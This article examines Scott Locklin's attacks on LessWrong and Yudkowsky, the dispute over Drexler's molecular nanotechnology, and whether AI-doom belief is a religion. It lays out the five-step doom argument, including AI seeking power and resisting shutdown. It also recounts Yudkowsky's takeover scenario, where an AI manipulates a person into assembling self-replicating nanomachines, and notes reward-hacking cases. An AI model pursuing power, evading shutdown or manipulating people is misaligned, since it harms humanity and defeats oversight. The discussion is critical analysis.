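# Scott Locklin's mockery of rationalist AI-risk arguments, LessWrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky

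## Scott Locklin's blog and the people it mocks

Scott Locklin is an American blogger, trained as a physicist, who writes abrasive attacks on technologies and academic fields that he considers frauds or fads. He writes mainly on his WordPress blog, *Locklin on science*, and also posts on Substack. The people he mocks include the rationalists, a movement centred on the San Francisco Bay Area that grew up around the forum LessWrong and its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Many rationalists think that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. The dispute over that belief is about whether the molecular machines in some doom scenarios are physically possible, whether belief in AI doom is a religion, and whether the people who spread it have ever built anything.

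Locklin took a doctorate in physics and then left the field. In a December 2025 post, he says he did well in the early years of graduate school, did less well when research funding shrank in the mid-1990s, took a break to do some technology consulting, and then finished. He could have stayed in physics, but the careers he saw there did not appeal to him. In *Conditional probability*, Locklin (2026) mentions a later job calculating how many people would probably see an advertisement. He calls himself "a mere statistical dabbler", but he writes as a practitioner and trusts his working experience over academic discussion.

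Locklin respects people for their results, though, rather than their credentials. In a review of a history of Victorian amateur astronomy, he admires the brewers and blacksmiths who made real discoveries and complains that science has since become "an elaborate welfare scheme for PhDs". This is relevant to his mockery of Yudkowsky, who has no degree either.

### LessWrong and Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers on Overcoming Bias, a group blog that started in November 2006. In March 2009 Yudkowsky moved his posts to a new site, LessWrong, as its founding material. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site for the related effective altruism movement, he arranged them in "sequences" for newcomers to read in order. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander soon became a regular contributor and later started his own blog. Around 2013 Yudkowsky turned mainly to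 writing fan fiction.

The EA Forum lists cognitive bias, existential risk (threats to the survival of humanity) and Bayesian epistemology (how a person should revise beliefs as evidence comes in) among the community's interests. Asterisk's *rat traps* describes LessWrong as the movement's "de facto common room", where members wrote small treatises on decision theory and were fond of tidy taxonomies. "16 Types of Useful Predictions" is a representative title.

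Yudkowsky, born in 1979, also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a private research nonprofit in Berkeley. The Wikipedia article *Eliezer Yudkowsky* credits him with the term "friendly artificial intelligence". He never went to college. The interviewer in Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* found "the arrogance of the autodidact" in his writing but still liked it.

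### The AI doom argument

Yudkowsky has made the case for two decades. He and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, present its current version in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human at nearly every mental task, would kill everyone on Earth if people built it with anything like today's methods. Their argument has five steps.

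1. Machines can surpass us. Yudkowsky and Soares treat intelligence as two kinds of work, predicting what will happen and steering towards a chosen outcome. They know of no law of nature that caps either at the human level. Transistors switch far faster than neurons fire, and a program can run in thousands of copies.

2. Intelligence does not fix goals. Skill at reaching an outcome leaves open which outcome to reach. A machine could understand human morality perfectly and have no wish to follow it, much as a good swindler understands the feelings of the victim. The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this the orthogonality thesis.

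3. Most goals reward gaining power. Whatever a machine is after, it will get more of it with more energy and more computers, and with nobody able to switch it off. One reader of Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's present blog, asked how an AI could come by a drive to reproduce when no genes had put one there. The reply was that it needs no such drive: a system that pursues any goal rationally will find copies of itself useful. Malice does not come into it either. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Book Review*, a notice of Tom Chivers's book on the rationalists, explains the fear by way of the woolly mammoth and the moa, which humans destroyed while pursuing other things.

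4. Training does not reliably instil the goals we want. Engineers do not write a modern AI's goals into it line by line. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and many different goals could produce the same good scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave humans a taste for sugar because sugar meant calories. Humans then invented sweeteners that have the taste and no calories. Nobody watching our ancestors eat fruit would have predicted that.

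5. The first failure may be the last. Engineers usually learn from things that break. Here they can practise only on systems too weak to kill them, and the method must then work, first time, on one that is strong enough. The authors' comparison is with space probes, which no one can fetch back for repair.

Yudkowsky and Soares conclude from this that governments should jointly ban anyone from building such a system. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten called the implied parallel with arms control a bad one, because the great powers built their nuclear, biological and chemical weapons before signing treaties on them, whereas the book proposes that they never start building. That is a serious objection to the ban, but it doesn't refute the five steps, since a danger can be real even if no treaty against it would work.

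Locklin's general view of technology conflicts with the first step. In a review of Vaclav Smil's *Invention and Innovation*, he shares Smil's lack of enthusiasm for the "AI hypewagon" and adds that the age of inventions that change how people live has "mostly been over for decades". Even if he were right about the pace, slow progress would only delay a superintelligence. It gives no reason to think one is impossible, and it has no bearing on steps two to five.

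### How a Locklin post works

None of the posts discussed in this section mentions the rationalists, LessWrong or Yudkowsky. The posts therefore don't help date Locklin's remarks about them, but they show how he attacks a field.

Locklin tends to give his verdict in the title. *Quantum computing as a field is obvious bullshit* (2019), which the cryptography blog Cryptologie linked to in February of that year, condemns an entire discipline, where another sceptic might have picked out one company or one inflated result. The word "obvious" implies that anybody who still believes in the field must be a fool or a crook. In late September 2025 Locklin posted *Further examples of group madness in technology* on Substack. The phrase "group madness" is cleverer than it looks, because it lets him treat the number of experts who disagree with him as a measure of how far the madness has spread rather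 than as evidence against him.

Some of the jokes contain a real argument. Earlier that month Locklin named a satire by Peter Gutmann and Stephan Neuhaus the best quantum computing paper of 2025. They used an 8-bit home computer, an abacus and a dog to match the published records for factoring numbers by quantum computer. Their serious point, which readers can check, is that the record-setters had picked numbers that were easy to factor.

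The five-sentence opening paragraph of Locklin's 16 January 2026 post on conditional probability illustrates his method. Conditional probability is the chance of one thing given that another has happened. For example, the chance of drawing an ace from a full pack is 4 in 52, but after ten cards without an ace, it is 4 in 42.

Locklin first says that physicists "have a hard time with" the idea, judging a whole profession before he gives any evidence. He then says he knows this is true for several reasons, mainly that he was taught physics well and hardly met the concept. This is an appeal to experience from a sample of one. Next he draws on his paid work instead of his education, saying the idea was indispensable in the advertising job. Finally, he admits that he was slow to grasp it and still struggles with it at times, but calls it "actually pretty simple". The admission is disarming, but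 it also makes the physicists look worse for missing something he considers simple.

The insult comes two paragraphs later, along with a claim that can be checked. Locklin went back to the two textbooks he had learned statistical mechanics from, one by Reif and one by Ma. The term is missing from Reif's index. Ma, he says, avoids it even when explaining the Fokker–Planck equation, whose purpose is to calculate a conditional probability. Locklin praises this as "a considerable intellectual achievement". It is a good joke and the best evidence in the post, though it covers only two books.

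Further on he gets careless. Locklin says that the Drake equation, the standard estimate of how many civilisations we might detect in the galaxy, multiplies a string of probabilities and leaves out the conditional ones. He seems to credit it to Enrico Fermi, who died in 1954; the astronomer Frank Drake wrote it in 1961. And the conditions are there. One factor is the fraction of suitable planets on which life appears, and the next is the fraction of *those* planets on which intelligence appears. Multiplying such factors is exactly what the theory of conditional probability prescribes:

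P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

He also suggests that the estimate neglects extinction. Drake's last factor, the length of time for which a civilisation sends out signals, covers it.

The same rule applies to the AI doom argument, which is a chain of five conditional steps. For example, someone who gives each step an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion about a 33 per cent chance. If each step has a 95 per cent chance, the conclusion has about a 77 per cent chance. A critic can therefore weaken the argument substantially by showing that one step is weak, but calling the whole chain obvious nonsense doesn't identify which step's probability should change.

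Locklin shares a hero with Yudkowsky, whom he mocks. His post celebrates the physicist E. T. Jaynes, whom he calls the "patron saint" of physicists who go into data science. Yudkowsky also reveres Jaynes, and became known partly for an essay teaching beginners Bayes's theorem, the basic rule of conditional probability. Both men learned the same lesson largely outside the classroom and came to believe that the professionals had missed it.

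### What the style buys and what it costs

Locklin explains his style with a line from the journalist H. L. Mencken, "One horse-laugh is worth ten thousand syllogisms." The approach has some merit, because a reader learns in one line what he thinks and can leave. He also has no grant to protect, so he can write what a junior physicist might say only in private. He is more candid about his limits than his reputation would suggest. In the January post he assumes that quantum computers are "obviously fake", and he likes an idea of Jaynes's about quantum entanglement partly because it would rule them out. But he admits that he is "in no position to adjudicate" whether Jaynes was right.

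Bluntness may also bring Locklin readers, though the evidence is thin because it comes from one list of posts. Of the eight most recent posts on his Substack in September 2025, the one with the broadest insult had a count of 48 beside it, and the other seven had counts of nine or fewer. That post was *Exercise science is not science*, and its subtitle extended the verdict to economics, computer science and "anything else with the word 'science' in the name".

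Locklin's writing can be imprecise. His post of 7 January 2026, *Optimizing for old battles*, is about bureaucracies that go on fighting problems they have already beaten. It opens by claiming, without a source, that this affects "about 3/4" of the managing class. In one example, he says the law forces manufacturers to put flame-retardant chemicals in furniture because an old Californian rule has become a federal one. But the version that became federal in 2021 was California's 2013 revision, a smouldering test that makers can pass without the chemicals, so Locklin was complaining about a problem that campaigners had already largely solved.

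Locklin's insults also put off people who might otherwise consider his arguments. In the same post, he makes an arguable point about cholesterol, that doctors may be managing a number that merely accompanies heart disease. But he also writes that public health officials who talk of adding anything to food or water should be "machine gunned into a ditch". Officials who see that are unlikely to read on to find out whether his medical argument is right.

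Rationalists can also dismiss critics without reading on. In Slate Star Codex's *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, a reply to critics other than Locklin, Alexander imagines an improv actor playing someone who criticises rationalists without having read anything about rationality. The actor's first line is that nobody is perfectly rational. Alexander compares such people with those who attack psychiatry for abuses that psychiatrists gave up long ago. He is right about a lot of uninformed criticism, but rationalists can easily dismiss a post that opens with a sneer as more of the same, even though it may go on to make a checkable claim.

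A user named scottlocklin on the technology forum Hacker News, who may or may not be the blogger, had collected 5,372 points, which mostly count other users' upvotes. The profile now describes the site as a place for people to "clap like trained seals" at corporate and academic propaganda, and adds, "Count me out."

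## The nanotechnology dispute and its link to AI doom scenarios

In August 2010 Locklin posted "Nano-nonsense: 25 years of charlatanry", an attack on the American engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler had proposed molecular nanotechnology, in which machines build objects by placing molecules precisely. In Yudkowsky's best-known account of how humanity might die, the AI uses such machines. If Drexler was wrong, that account fails, though the wider case for AI doom may still hold.

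### Drexler's proposal

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler started from the living cell. A ribosome builds proteins by reading instructions from a strand of RNA and joining small molecules in the specified order. Drexler wanted artificial machines, which he called assemblers, to do something similar with a far wider range of materials. In a process called mechanosynthesis, an assembler would grip a reactive molecule, carry it to a chosen spot on a workpiece and hold it there until a bond formed.

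An assembler that can build almost anything can build another assembler. Drexler imagined one that copies itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours, or 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion of them. If the raw materials held out, the copies would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. This became known as the "grey goo" scenario. Drexler connected it with AI from the start. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) quotes his 1986 warning that assemblers and thinking machines both threaten life on Earth.

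Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctorate at MIT, set out designs for gears, bearings and arms, mostly in stiff, diamond-like materials.

### Locklin's objections

A commenter summarised Locklin's post in *For FAI* (friendly AI), a 2013 LessWrong thread about whether people worried about AI should bring up nanotechnology. In this summary, Locklin's main charge is that Drexler speculated too early and contributed nothing useful to science or engineering. Locklin accepts that technologies with similar powers may come eventually, but gives Drexler no credit for bringing them closer. He also suggests that Drexler made serious errors in physics, though the commenter says he "isn't very clear about what they are". Another commenter's verdict on Locklin was "Flamebait", and a third saw little sign that he had read *Nanosystems*.

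The lack of results is the easiest complaint to check. Forty years after *Engines of Creation*, nobody has built an assembler. The most famous demonstration of moving atoms was in 1989, when two IBM researchers spelled out the company's name in 35 xenon atoms. It took 22 hours at four degrees above absolute zero, according to *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor*, an essay by a writer with a degree in the subject. Drexler's predicted dates have also fared badly. In 1995 he forecast complete assemblers by 2026. His 1986 book offered hope that medicine would overtake ageing for people then under thirty, but a LessWrong reader who was 27 at the time reported in 2013 that this had not happened.

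Missed forecast dates are stronger evidence against the forecaster than against the physics. Yudkowsky made a similar point in *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?* (2007), three years before Locklin's post. He thought it silly to call molecular nanotechnology pseudoscience just because no one had seen it work, since Drexler had reasoned from accepted science. But he also called its feasibility "merely a best guess" that might rest on a hidden flaw.

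Drexler defends drawing designs without doing experiments as "exploratory engineering", which means working out what known physical law permits before anyone has the tools to build it. His precedent, which Hanson quotes in *My Critique Of Drexler*, is Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who worked out the principles of space rockets decades before anyone flew one. *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems* adds Babbage and Lovelace, who did the same for computers, but still counts the lack of experimental progress as a reason for doubt. The rocket precedent is weaker than it looks, because Tsiolkovsky's readers had already seen gunpowder rockets fly. The nearest thing Drexler can point to is the cell, which doesn't work the way his machines would.

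That difference is where the physics comes in, and other critics have been far more specific about it than Locklin. Everything at room temperature jiggles. If a spring of stiffness *s* holds a part in place, the part typically strays by

x = √(k_B T / s)

where k_B T, the thermal energy, is about 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A floppy part with a stiffness of 0.1 newtons per metre strays about 0.2 nanometres, more than the distance between neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond. At 10 newtons per metre it strays only 0.02 nanometres, and could hit the right atom. This is why Drexler wanted stiff materials. Surfaces are a separate problem. A cube a thousand times smaller has a thousand times as much surface for its volume, so forces that hardly matter to a wristwatch can make tiny parts stick together.

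The British physicist Richard Jones accepts that machines can work at the scale of single molecules, since cells are full of them. His doubts in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* concern surface forces, random thermal motion and the unfinished state of Drexler's designs. Cells tolerate and even exploit these forces and this motion, whereas Drexler's gears would have to overcome them. A commenter in *The hard limits of hard nanotech*, a LessWrong discussion of Jones's critique, calls the critique an attack on a straw man, because Drexler's supporters already knew that his first designs were naive. That objection is fair to the later designs, but they are still designs rather than working parts.

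The most famous critic, the Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley, argued that an assembler's "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the atoms they were placing and too sticky to let go of them. Drexler replied, in the exchange that Baum introduced, that he had never proposed such fingers and that his tools would hold molecules much as enzymes do. Smalley answered that enzymes need water, and that a machine working in water could never make steel or silicon. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who works on mechanosynthesis, thinks Smalley raised some important criticisms but "misunderstood key aspects" of the proposal, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly*. So Smalley's refutation was partly mistaken, but the problems of heat and surfaces remain.

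Self-copying has limits as well. A physics professor had told one contributor to the 2013 thread, "We already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." *E. coli* can double in 20 minutes but hasn't consumed the planet. Another contributor considered a more conservative design, a bus-sized factory that takes a week to copy itself. Covering the Earth would take about 13 trillion of them, or 44 doublings in 44 weeks. He suspected the waste heat would cook everything before that.

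### The reply that nobody tried

In a rebuttal of Locklin, the technology blog Next Big Future argued that the billions governments spent on "nanotechnology" went to chemistry and materials science under a new label. It said that almost no one was funding molecular machines, so their absence doesn't show whether Drexler's idea could work.

The facts about the money are right. *Nano a Gigantic Label* (2003) reported that little, if any, nanotechnology funding was going to projects like Drexler's, and quoted the nanotechnology author Mark Ratner on scientists who were "dressing (their research) up". Drexler similarly says in a 2006 note to his book that researchers who already worked on thin films and small particles found that the new word multiplied interest in their work. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, defines the terms so that carbon nanotubes and DNA origami count as nanotechnology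 but not as atomically precise manufacturing, because nobody can program them to build large objects.

The inference is also sound, as far as it goes. If assemblers are possible but hardly anyone tries to build one, the chance of having none by now might be 95 per cent. If they are impossible, the chance is 100 per cent, so their absence barely favours the sceptic. But if a large, serious effort would succeed half the time when assemblers are possible, its failure would favour the sceptic by two to one.

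Drexler's supporters say nobody tried because of politics, and they have a case. Washington dropped a planned federal study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and a writer in The New Atlantis wanted it reinstated so that Drexler's opponents could try to prove him wrong. But Drexler told MIT Technology Review in 1999 that he had never applied for a federal grant. Moriarty applied for public money in Britain and got it. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* asked why enthusiasts could pay for a Singularity University in the middle of a financial crisis but not for feasibility experiments. Washington politics also can't explain why no one built an assembler in China, Japan or Korea. Jones, also in The New Atlantis, said the American quarrel was irrelevant in those countries and estimated that the United States did only a quarter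 to a third of the world's nanotechnology.

The rebuttal also fails to refute Locklin's main charge, and even supports it. *How Nanotechnology Survived The Failure of Its Metaphor* puts American federal spending on nanotechnology at up to $45 billion since 2001 and lists the field's products, including the quantum dots in television screens and the fatty particles that carry mRNA vaccines into cells. If all of that was ordinary chemistry, Drexler's designs contributed very little to it. Next Big Future has shown that the idea is untested, but not that Drexler's work was useful.

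### Nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenarios

Yudkowsky feared nanotechnology before he feared AI. Around 2000, he expected nanotechnology to arrive no later than 2010, considered its deliberate misuse a "virtual certainty", and hoped that superintelligent AI would arrive first. The institute that became MIRI set out to speed up AI development. He later decided that AI was the greater danger and came to see nanotechnology as a weapon it might use.

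"AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) describes a scenario in which an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that turn them into proteins, and persuades an unsuspecting person to mix them in a beaker. The proteins form a tiny factory that builds better machinery, which then builds "diamondoid bacteria". These live on sunlight and air, spread through the atmosphere, hide in human bloodstreams and "strike on a timer".

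In the 2013 thread, LessWrong readers brought Locklin's attack on Drexler into the argument over AI. The thread's author, who was finishing a doctorate in computational materials science, accepted that a superintelligence would be dangerous, but said the habit of passing over the physics set off "every crackpot alarm." He compared building with molecules to making any Lego model you like by shaking a bin of bricks while blindfolded. Yudkowsky pointed him to *Nanosystems* and replied, "There's lots and lots of physics." The student admitted that he hadn't read the book, and other commenters told him to find the faulty page before complaining, the same objection they had to Locklin.

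One exchange in the thread did get down to physics. In an earlier version of the scenario, Yudkowsky had suggested that the AI might send instructions to the first proteins through a loudspeaker. A sceptic worked out the shortest audible wavelength in water:

λ = v / f = 1,500 m/s ÷ 20,000 Hz ≈ 7.5 cm

That is tens of millions of times too long to pick out one molecular machine from its neighbours. A defender answered that small microphones can pick up long waves, and another commenter suggested giving each machine its own address, so that all of them receive the message but only one acts on it. The objection fails, but it can be checked, and Locklin's post would have been better with a few more objections like it.

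The most damaging comment came from someone who had tried to make a career in molecular nanotechnology between about 1997 and 2003. The commenter thought that Drexler gets the physics right, but that Yudkowsky's claims about how easily an AI could build the machines "go well beyond what Drexler has claimed". The complaint about missing experiments therefore applies more strongly to Yudkowsky than to Drexler, because engineers might spend decades testing Drexler's designs, while Yudkowsky's AI has to go from an email to a working factory with almost no time in the laboratory.

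The dispute is partly about whether a superintelligence could skip the experiments. The equations that govern molecules are known, but the computation needed to solve them exactly grows steeply with every added particle, so chemists use approximations and check them against measurements. Yudkowsky's defenders reply that evolution built molecular machines by blind trial and error, and that an AI would need far fewer trials. That is plausible, but the doom scenario requires an AI to succeed with almost no trials.

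### The search for diamondoid bacteria

A computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the 2022 scenario in *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), with help from Moriarty. Yudkowsky had coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria", and there was no scientific literature on the subject. The closest real research was on diamond mechanosynthesis. Theorists had simulated tools for placing carbon atoms, but experimenters had not built even a simple diamond structure with them. titotal concluded that such nanobots were very unlikely to arrive in the next few decades, even with help from AI.

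Some readers were delighted to see an actual argument rather than complaints. Others objected that titotal had shown only what humans can't do yet, and that everyone already agreed existing techniques were not enough. The objection is logically correct, but anyone who expects a superintelligence to overcome the obstacles needs some reason to think intelligence can remove them, and finding one starts with listing the obstacles.

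Laboratory progress since then has been very small. In 2025 the Canadian company CBN Nano Technologies reported that it could reliably pull single hydrogen atoms off the tip of a microscope with a purpose-built molecule. This is a step in mechanosynthesis, but it is very far from a factory. The protein half of Yudkowsky's scenario has proved much more accurate. Programs now predict how proteins fold and help design new ones that work, which won their developers the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Yudkowsky was right to expect this, and it makes an attack with engineered biology more plausible than one with diamond.

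### The doom argument without nanotechnology

Yudkowsky defends the scenario as only an illustration. In "AGI Ruin" he presents it as a lower bound: a superintelligence would find something at least as good. Someone playing chess against a much stronger program can be sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. One commenter in the 2013 thread said that the argument holds even if molecular nanotechnology is impossible, but that the example gives people "an obvious intuitive path to the apocalypse". The thread's author thought the example instead drove away physicists who might otherwise have listened. He suggested that an AI could more believably gain power by manipulating people and rigging elections.

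The defence is mostly right. Nanotechnology does not appear in any of the five steps of the doom argument, and a superintelligence might kill most people with an engineered disease. Yudkowsky and Soares use such a disease in the scenario in their 2025 book. So even if Locklin is right about everything Drexler wrote, he would still have to answer the doom argument.

Still, the nanotechnology example mattered to the argument because it let the AI kill everyone at once, without warning and without needing anyone afterwards. An AI that lacks molecular machines depends on people to run the power stations and make the chips, so it would soon stop running if it killed them too early. It would first have to build robots and factories to replace them, which takes time and is hard to hide, and keep people working for it in the meantime. That gives people a chance to notice and perhaps stop it, so the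 claim that the first failure will also be the last becomes less certain. How much less depends on whether people would recognise what they were seeing and could still switch the AI off.

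## The charge that AI doom is a religion

Critics have long compared the rationalists to a religious sect. No traceable post by Locklin makes this comparison, and the detailed versions of it come from other people. The closest he comes is "The Myth of Technological Progress", an article for the far-right web magazine Alternative Right. According to the blogger Malcolm Pollack's summary, it argues that real technological progress has slowed in recent decades and sometimes reversed, as when airlines gave up supersonic flight. Pollack sets this against belief in the Singularity, a moment when advances in AI and other fields would accelerate one another and transform human life. Locklin was therefore disputing a prediction without calling the people who believe it a sect.

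Other critics did use religious terms. In June 2010 the science writer John Horgan mocked the "cult" around the Singularity and its best-known champion, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. The web developer Maciej Cegłowski later gave a talk, summarised in Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026), in which he called the fear of AI "Religion 2.0", with immortality and a God that believers build themselves.

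The most developed version of this charge comes from the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) describe Yudkowsky and Soares's book as closer to theology than to science. They mean more than that it sounds religious or is wrong, since a flat-Earther is also wrong but at least starts from something people can see. They argue that Yudkowsky and Soares reason at length about immensely powerful beings that don't exist, explain themselves in parables, and conclude that the end is coming.

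Taken together, the critics object to five things: an apocalypse, a prophet, a scripture, a closed community and a belief that nothing could refute.

### The apocalypse

Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, finds a religious promise in technologists' language: the world is broken and the body is bound to die, but technology will fix both. That description fits Kurzweil's Singularity much better than Yudkowsky's present position. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, superintelligence would kill everyone, including those who believe the warning, and the only way to prevent this is an international treaty.

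*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, which began as a paper for a religious studies class, argues that AI doom's likeness to religion should lower our confidence in it. Its author is 95 per cent sure that the likeness exists but uncertain how much it should matter. The paper also appeals to the long record of failed predictions that the world would end. But any such record could contain only failures, because a correct prediction would have left nobody to look back on it. The record does show that humans are prone to this kind of false alarm, which is a good reason to check the argument for AI doom carefully but can't replace checking it. Astronomers watch for asteroids even though a strike would resemble the fire from the sky of religious prophecy.

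The comparison to religion also fits opponents of AI-risk arguments. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen complained that an AI-risk "cult" was holding back a magnificent future, and the backlash he belongs to was itself turning into a religion of the engineers. If resembling a religion were enough to refute a view about AI, it would also refute Andreessen's.

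The philosopher Émile Torres makes the broadest form of the charge, calling rationalism, effective altruism, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits) and several other movements, taken together, a secular religion. Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race* (2026) reports that other scholars also see these movements as connected. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* replies that people pick and choose among them, so an effective altruist can worry about advanced AI and have no interest in transhumanism. This is a good answer to the claim that people in these movements all share one creed, but it leaves open whether the worry about AI is correct.

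### The prophet and the scripture

The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley’s Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion* describes Yudkowsky as "a kind of prophetic hero" and retells the story of Roko's Basilisk. A LessWrong user called Roko suggested that a future AI might torture everyone who had heard of it and failed to help build it. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying it had done psychological damage. The episode was embarrassing for a forum devoted to open argument, and it understandably made outsiders think of hell and heresy. But the basilisk is not one of the five steps in the doom argument, so people can reject it and still accept all five.

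Prophets also don't usually reverse their message. In the comments on the essay by Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky points out that he has changed MIRI's public mission twice. In 2001 he told its main backer, who was funding a rush to build advanced AI, that making such a system safe might be a problem. In the early 2020s he announced that the technical work on safety would not finish in time, and MIRI turned mostly to warning the public. Another commenter says that Yudkowsky's core views date from about 2005 and that the success of deep learning has not changed them. Both can be right, since he has changed his plans but kept his central forecast.

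Yudkowsky's founding essays, the sequences, are the nearest thing to a scripture. *Leaving LessWrong for a more rational life* is a 2015 farewell from someone who ran a reading group on them. The organiser had concluded that the essays teach readers to treat thought experiments as evidence, and cited asteroid research as the right way to study a danger. Astronomers built telescopes to find asteroids' orbits, collected meteorites to learn what asteroids are made of, and fired projectiles to measure the damage.

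The longest reply conceded a good deal and was more critical of the sequences than believers usually are of their scripture. Its writer called them wordy and short of citations, was annoyed that they did not change when critics found faults in them, and had never bothered with the one on quantum physics. The writer would rather newcomers read the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow*. The reply also pointed out that the organiser, who had complained about reasoning by analogy, was now reasoning by analogy from asteroids to AI.

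### The groups that did go wrong

Real cases support the charge that rationalists form a closed community. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, the rationalist Ozy Brennan counts perhaps half a dozen small rationalist groups with very strange beliefs. Brennan interviewed ten people who had been in or near such groups. Brennan's interviewees included exes and former clients. The most notorious group is the Zizians, vegan anarchists whom Brennan connects with six violent deaths. At Leverage Research, an independent research organisation, staff began using "demons" as a metaphor for mental habits that spread from person to person. Many came to believe literally in the occult, and rival factions fought each other with rituals.

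Academics who study cults often treat the beliefs as secondary and look for isolation, lost sleep or a manipulative leader. Most of Brennan's interviewees said the beliefs were the main cause in their case. According to Brennan, the Zizians turned violent because they accepted an obscure version of decision theory under which one should always escalate when threatened. Rationalists admire people who take an idea seriously and act on it even when the action is odd, which is dangerous when the idea is wrong.

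Brennan also blames the sequences for promising that a reader can learn an art of thinking, solve every personal problem and join the few who will shape humanity's future. This promise appeals most to people whose lives are going badly. Fear of AI makes the problem worse, because someone who expects human extinction and lacks the skills to prevent it may join any project that claims to help.

But the fear alone doesn't produce a cult. Members of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, also believed that the future depended on them, but they learned to drive and found programming jobs. Brennan thinks groups stay healthy when they have outside tasks at which they can visibly fail, and go bad when they spend ten hours at a time discussing one another's feelings. Some of the bad groups also cut themselves off from other rationalists, who might have changed their minds.

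Brennan says Yudkowsky keeps his distance from the community's organisations, surrounds himself with people who disagree with him and rarely tells his fans to do anything except read his fiction. This would make him an unlikely cult leader. One interviewee suspected that rationalist groups fail no more often than other groups, only in more interesting ways. Brennan gives no figures to settle this.

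Brennan advises people to believe an argument less the longer and more abstract its reasoning is, especially if it concludes that nothing else matters. This advice applies to the doom argument itself.

### How people came to believe it

In *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?*, Newport argues that the rationalists had thought about rogue AI for so long that when AI suddenly improved, they couldn't help concluding that events had proved them right, which also made them the potential saviours of humanity. If he is right, that explains why they believe in AI doom, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. Someone who lived through a house fire as a child may worry about wiring for the rest of their life, but finding out whether the wiring is faulty requires inspecting it.

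How people came to a belief does matter when someone cites the number of believers as evidence. Agreement among a hundred people is good evidence for an argument if each of them worked through it and found it sound, but it adds nothing if they accepted the argument because their friends did, since they would have believed it whether or not it was sound. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher who knew members of two of Brennan's groups, says of rationalists that they "do outsource their thinking to others, but not to the typical authorities." To that extent, agreement on LessWrong is weak evidence. But group pressure there can't explain everyone who holds the belief. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who didn't come from the forum, also warns that AI could wipe out humanity.

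Commenters on the essay by Barnett and colleagues argued about whose motives were worse. One found it hard to trust people whose company profits from faster AI. Another replied that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000, and that they would lose this income if they stopped being afraid. Yudkowsky answered that a donor had once given him cryptocurrency partly so that he could afford to change his mind. Barnett thinks that money influences people less than is commonly supposed and that their friends' opinions matter more, and he points to billionaires who campaign for higher taxes. He is probably right, but his own friends presumably influence him too. Both sides can question each other's motives in this way, so doing so doesn't show which side is right.

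### Whether anything could refute it

A claim is unfalsifiable if no possible observation would count against it. Barnett and colleagues ask Yudkowsky and Soares for predictions about the weaker AI systems that already exist, not for a demonstration with a murderous superintelligence. Every day millions of people use AI in situations that its training never covered, yet Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that hardly anyone had caught one plotting to kill humanity. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that friendly behaviour reveals little, because companies train chatbots to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that, by the same reasoning, a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everyone.

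It is possible to work out how much friendly behaviour should count. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a new AI has a 90 per cent chance of behaving well in tests if the doom argument is right, and a 99 per cent chance if it is wrong. Someone who starts at 50 per cent and sees good behaviour should lower their belief in the argument to

0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) ≈ 48%

and someone who sees bad behaviour should raise it to

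0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) ≈ 91%

So Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently treat good behaviour as weak evidence and bad behaviour as strong evidence, but they can't treat good behaviour as no evidence. Ten well-behaved systems would lower the figure to about 28 per cent if the results were independent. A million pleasant conversations with a single model are much weaker evidence than a million independent results, because they all depend on the same training.

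The essay's title also claims more than the essay shows. Yudkowsky and Soares list cases of AI behaving badly, including the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", as signs of alien drives. Barnett and colleagues reply that such behaviour is all too human and therefore counts against the theory. But if evidence can count against the theory, the theory is falsifiable. Their better complaint is that the theory's defenders have never made clear predictions and have always found the latest evidence compatible with their existing views.

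One commenter denied Yudkowsky any credit for foreseeing that AIs would cheat at their tasks, since researchers had seen it before he wrote about it. In a 1998 experiment, a simulated cyclist earned a reward for riding towards a goal but no penalty for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter is right about the credit, but this also means that this part of the doom argument rests on experiments rather than parables.

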